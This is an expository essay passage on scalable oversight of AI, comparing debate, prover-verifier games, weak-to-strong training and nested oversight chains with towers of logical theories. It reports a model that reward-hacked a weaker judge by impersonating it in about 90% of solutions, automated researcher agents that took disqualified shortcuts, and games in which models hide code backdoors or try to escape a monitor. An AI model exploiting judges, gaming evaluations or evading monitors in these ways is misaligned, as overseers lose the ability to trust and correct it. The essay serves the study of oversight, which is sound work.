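Training is a harder test than judging finished models, because a model rewarded for convincing a judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with rewards based only on the verdicts of a fixed, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic.

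Adding a critic, which earned rewards when the judge rejected a solution, largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. More importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak. This matters because, when the right answers are unknown, nobody can tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

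This success depended on limiting how much the critic could write. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also point out that their judge and trained model had similar architectures and training data, which would not be true of a person overseeing a far more capable AI.

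### Answers that a weaker verifier can check

Another approach trains a model to write answers that a weaker one can check. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, call a model's answers checkable if some verifier meets two conditions:

- **Completeness:** it accepts the model's answer whenever that answer is correct.
- **Soundness:** it never accepts a wrong answer, whatever argument comes with it.

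Soundness here is a property of the verifier, not of a theory. A correct proof checker for a sound theory is sound, but a learned verifier can only approach soundness.

In an earlier version of this method, from 2024, the model trained to be checkable reached 60% accuracy on school mathematics problems, against 80% for one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee divide the work between a solver, which first learns to find correct answers, and a translator, which then rewrites each solution so that the verifier can check it, keeping the solver's answer. A second, "sneaky" translator writes arguments for wrong answers. They prove that when this game is in equilibrium, the first translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound.

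That theorem describes an ideal game, and real training only approximates it. In Kim and Lee's experiment, the translated solutions were 56.9% accurate and the solver's own were 57.0%, so translating solutions to make them checkable barely reduced accuracy. But the models were small, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer using only checks that each have a bounded chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is at most one half and the checks are independent, a false claim has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing ten of them. The reviewer has to trust the bound and the independence of the checks, but not the model.

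### Learning from a weaker teacher

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues studied strong models trained on a weaker model's labels, and called the effect they found weak-to-strong generalization. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarizes their result: the strong model does better than its supervisor but does not reach its full capability. This is evidence that if the teacher is good enough, the student will be at least as good.

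Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered. A score of 0 means the student only matches its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would after training on correct labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters to teach a four-billion-parameter model to judge which of two chat responses is better. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as automated researchers, reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000.

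The result was less impressive elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored them using the correct labels. The student never saw those labels, but the search for a good method depended on them. People overseeing a model on questions they can't answer would have no such server. Some agents took shortcuts. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and had the strong model choose it without consulting the teacher. The researchers understood the task well enough to catch entries like this, and disqualified them.

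Conditional links of this kind can also fail on unfamiliar data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka et al., 2025) found that simple weak-to-strong training on such data often leaves the student worse than its teachers. *Trust Functions* (2026) identifies confident but wrong labels as a particular danger. The claim that the student is reliable if the teacher is may be true of chat responses and false of code, whereas PRA's proof that the consistency of ZF implies that of ZFC + CH covers every possible derivation.

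### Nested oversight

In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which people then trust to oversee one that is stronger still. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2018 proposal of this kind by Jan Leike and colleagues, in which AI systems that predict human preferences help train successively more capable ones.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often nested oversight would work. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it:

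- **Mafia:** five villagers try to identify the killer among them.
- **Debate:** a judge tries to find the right answer while two debaters argue.
- **Backdoor Code:** a reviewer looks for a flaw that another model has hidden in a program.
- **Wargames:** a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company.

From the results they calculated chess-style ratings for each model in each role, and compared these with a general measure of the model's ability. An overseer rated d points above its opponent wins with probability

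1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Adding steps to the chain makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, that each point of general ability adds one point in either role, and that the final target is 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

| Number of steps | Overseer's advantage at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
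|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 300 | 85% | 52% |

Splitting the task into two steps works best here. Without the initial advantage, the split would lower the success rate from 9% with a single step to 6%.

Engels and colleagues used the ratings from their games to estimate the success rate for a 400-point gap with the best number of steps. The estimates were 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 9.4% for Wargames and 51.7% for Debate, where a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The estimates fell further for larger gaps, except that Debate's levelled off at around 50%.

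Engels and colleagues projected these figures by measuring single steps and multiplying the probabilities, and they warn that real steps may depend on one another. Their models deceived the overseer because they were instructed to. Those models are also now well behind the best ones, so the method is more useful today than the percentages.

### Ten links and shared errors

The risk of failure can compound along a chain of AI overseers in a way that it doesn't in a tower of theories. Suppose a chain has ten links and each holds with probability 0.99. If failures are independent, all ten hold with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. With 69 links, at least one failure is slightly more likely than not.

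Shared training data or a shared developer can make links fail together. If each link still holds with probability 0.99, this makes the whole chain more likely to hold, because one failure is enough to break it and it is better for failures to coincide. If all ten links always fail together, the chain holds with probability 0.99. If half of each link's 1% risk comes from a flaw that all ten share, the figure is about 0.95. By a theorem of probability, it can't be below 0.90 or above 0.99, however the failures are related. (If 0.99 is instead the chance that a link holds given that all earlier ones have, the product 0.904 is exact and independence doesn't matter.)

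Shared flaws are harmful when overseers are meant to back each other up. Suppose ten models check the same answer, and each misses a certain kind of error 1% of the time. If their misses are independent, all ten will miss it once in 10²⁰ cases. If half of each model's misses come from a shared flaw, all ten will miss it about once in 200. The estimate of 0.99 can also be too high if the model that measured it shares flaws with the models in the chain.

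Evidence suggests that AI models share many errors. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on four-option questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. The 33% baseline is a little too low, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

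*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose outcomes were known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Training on much the same public text is one possible cause, but the study could not separate it from others, such as similar training methods. These models are old by now, but the result is a reason not to assume that models from different companies give independent opinions.

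Shared training data is a good reason to give up the default assumption of independence. Christiano and colleagues also note that a probability based on that default accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that someone will later discover a connection. The figure of 0.90 for ten independent links has the same limitation.

### A limit on systems that people trust

One result in the style of Gödel does apply directly to AI systems, including neural networks. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, define three properties of a system that can answer a question or say "don't know":

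- **Accurate:** it never gives a wrong answer.
- **Trusted:** its users assume that it is accurate, for whatever reason.
- **Human-level:** whenever a human can provably solve a problem, it has some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system has all three. In the simplest case, a system A always finishes and gives the same answer to the same question. Let G be a program that runs A on the question of whether G halts. If A outputs "yes", G runs forever. Otherwise, G halts.

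1. If A answered "yes", G would run forever and A would be wrong.
2. A is accurate, so it doesn't answer "yes".
3. G therefore stops.

Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and conclude that G halts, but A can't give that answer. Retraining A to handle G doesn't remove the limit, because the new system has a new program of the same kind. Similar results hold for planning and for finding paths through networks. The limit also remains if A is allowed some error. If A always finishes and its stated probabilities are within 0.25 of the truth, some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but A always abstains on it.

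The users' advantage comes from assuming that A is accurate, not from better reasoning. This assumption has the same role as Con(PA) does when someone adds it to PA. If A is not accurate, the users' argument has a false premise and G may run forever. A second AI system that assumed A to be accurate could also conclude that G halts. Panigrahy and Sharan accordingly don't claim that people can out-reason every AI system.

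The theorem can be extended to an overseer that decides whether programs are harmful, provided that the overseer always finishes and does no harm itself. Such an overseer must withhold approval from some program that its users can show to be harmless. This matters little, because the program is an artificial one built around the overseer, and withholding approval lets no harm through. The theorem's conditions are also very strict, since "accurate" means never wrong on any input, and no present model comes close to that.

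### How far the comparison with theories goes

A neural network has no axioms, so it has no fixed set of theorems that could be consistent. A model could still be called consistent if it never contradicted itself, but models often do. Consistency is harder for a model to achieve than for a theory, but it also matters less, because a single contradiction makes a theory useless, while a model that contradicts itself about history may still be good at checking code.

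Reliability also varies by task, as it did between mathematics and coding in the weak-to-strong experiments, so a claim that one model can oversee another has to specify the task.

A third difference is that a model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it, while a theory has the same theorems whether or not anyone examines it. Experiments in which researchers instruct a model to deceive don't show how a model would act if it had learned to behave well only during tests. Kenton and colleagues told some models to give wrong answers and found that training soon overrode the instruction, because correct answers earned more reward. They describe this as a relatively mild test and leave learned misbehaviour to later work.

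These differences support the view that the logical results have little bearing on AI oversight. Developers rely on tests and experience, which Gödel's theorem doesn't restrict, and nobody is trying to prove in PA that a language model is honest. Oversight would have the same problems even if Gödel's theorem were false: critics could win by writing more, models could impersonate their judges, and overseers could share wrong answers. Christiano and colleagues want a formal account of reasoning about complex systems, but they also think many questions about how such systems behave are too hard to settle by proof.

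This view is mostly right for today's learned systems, because the useful lessons about chains come from probability and experiments, which don't depend on incompleteness. It goes too far where learned systems produce formal proofs, since the limits on what Lean can prove about its own logic are the same whether a person or an AI system writes the proof. It also goes too far if developers want a proof that everything a successor will ever conclude is true. Tests can't provide such a proof, and if the successor reasons in a theory at least as strong as the one used for the proof, Löb's theorem applies to the developers as it does to M.
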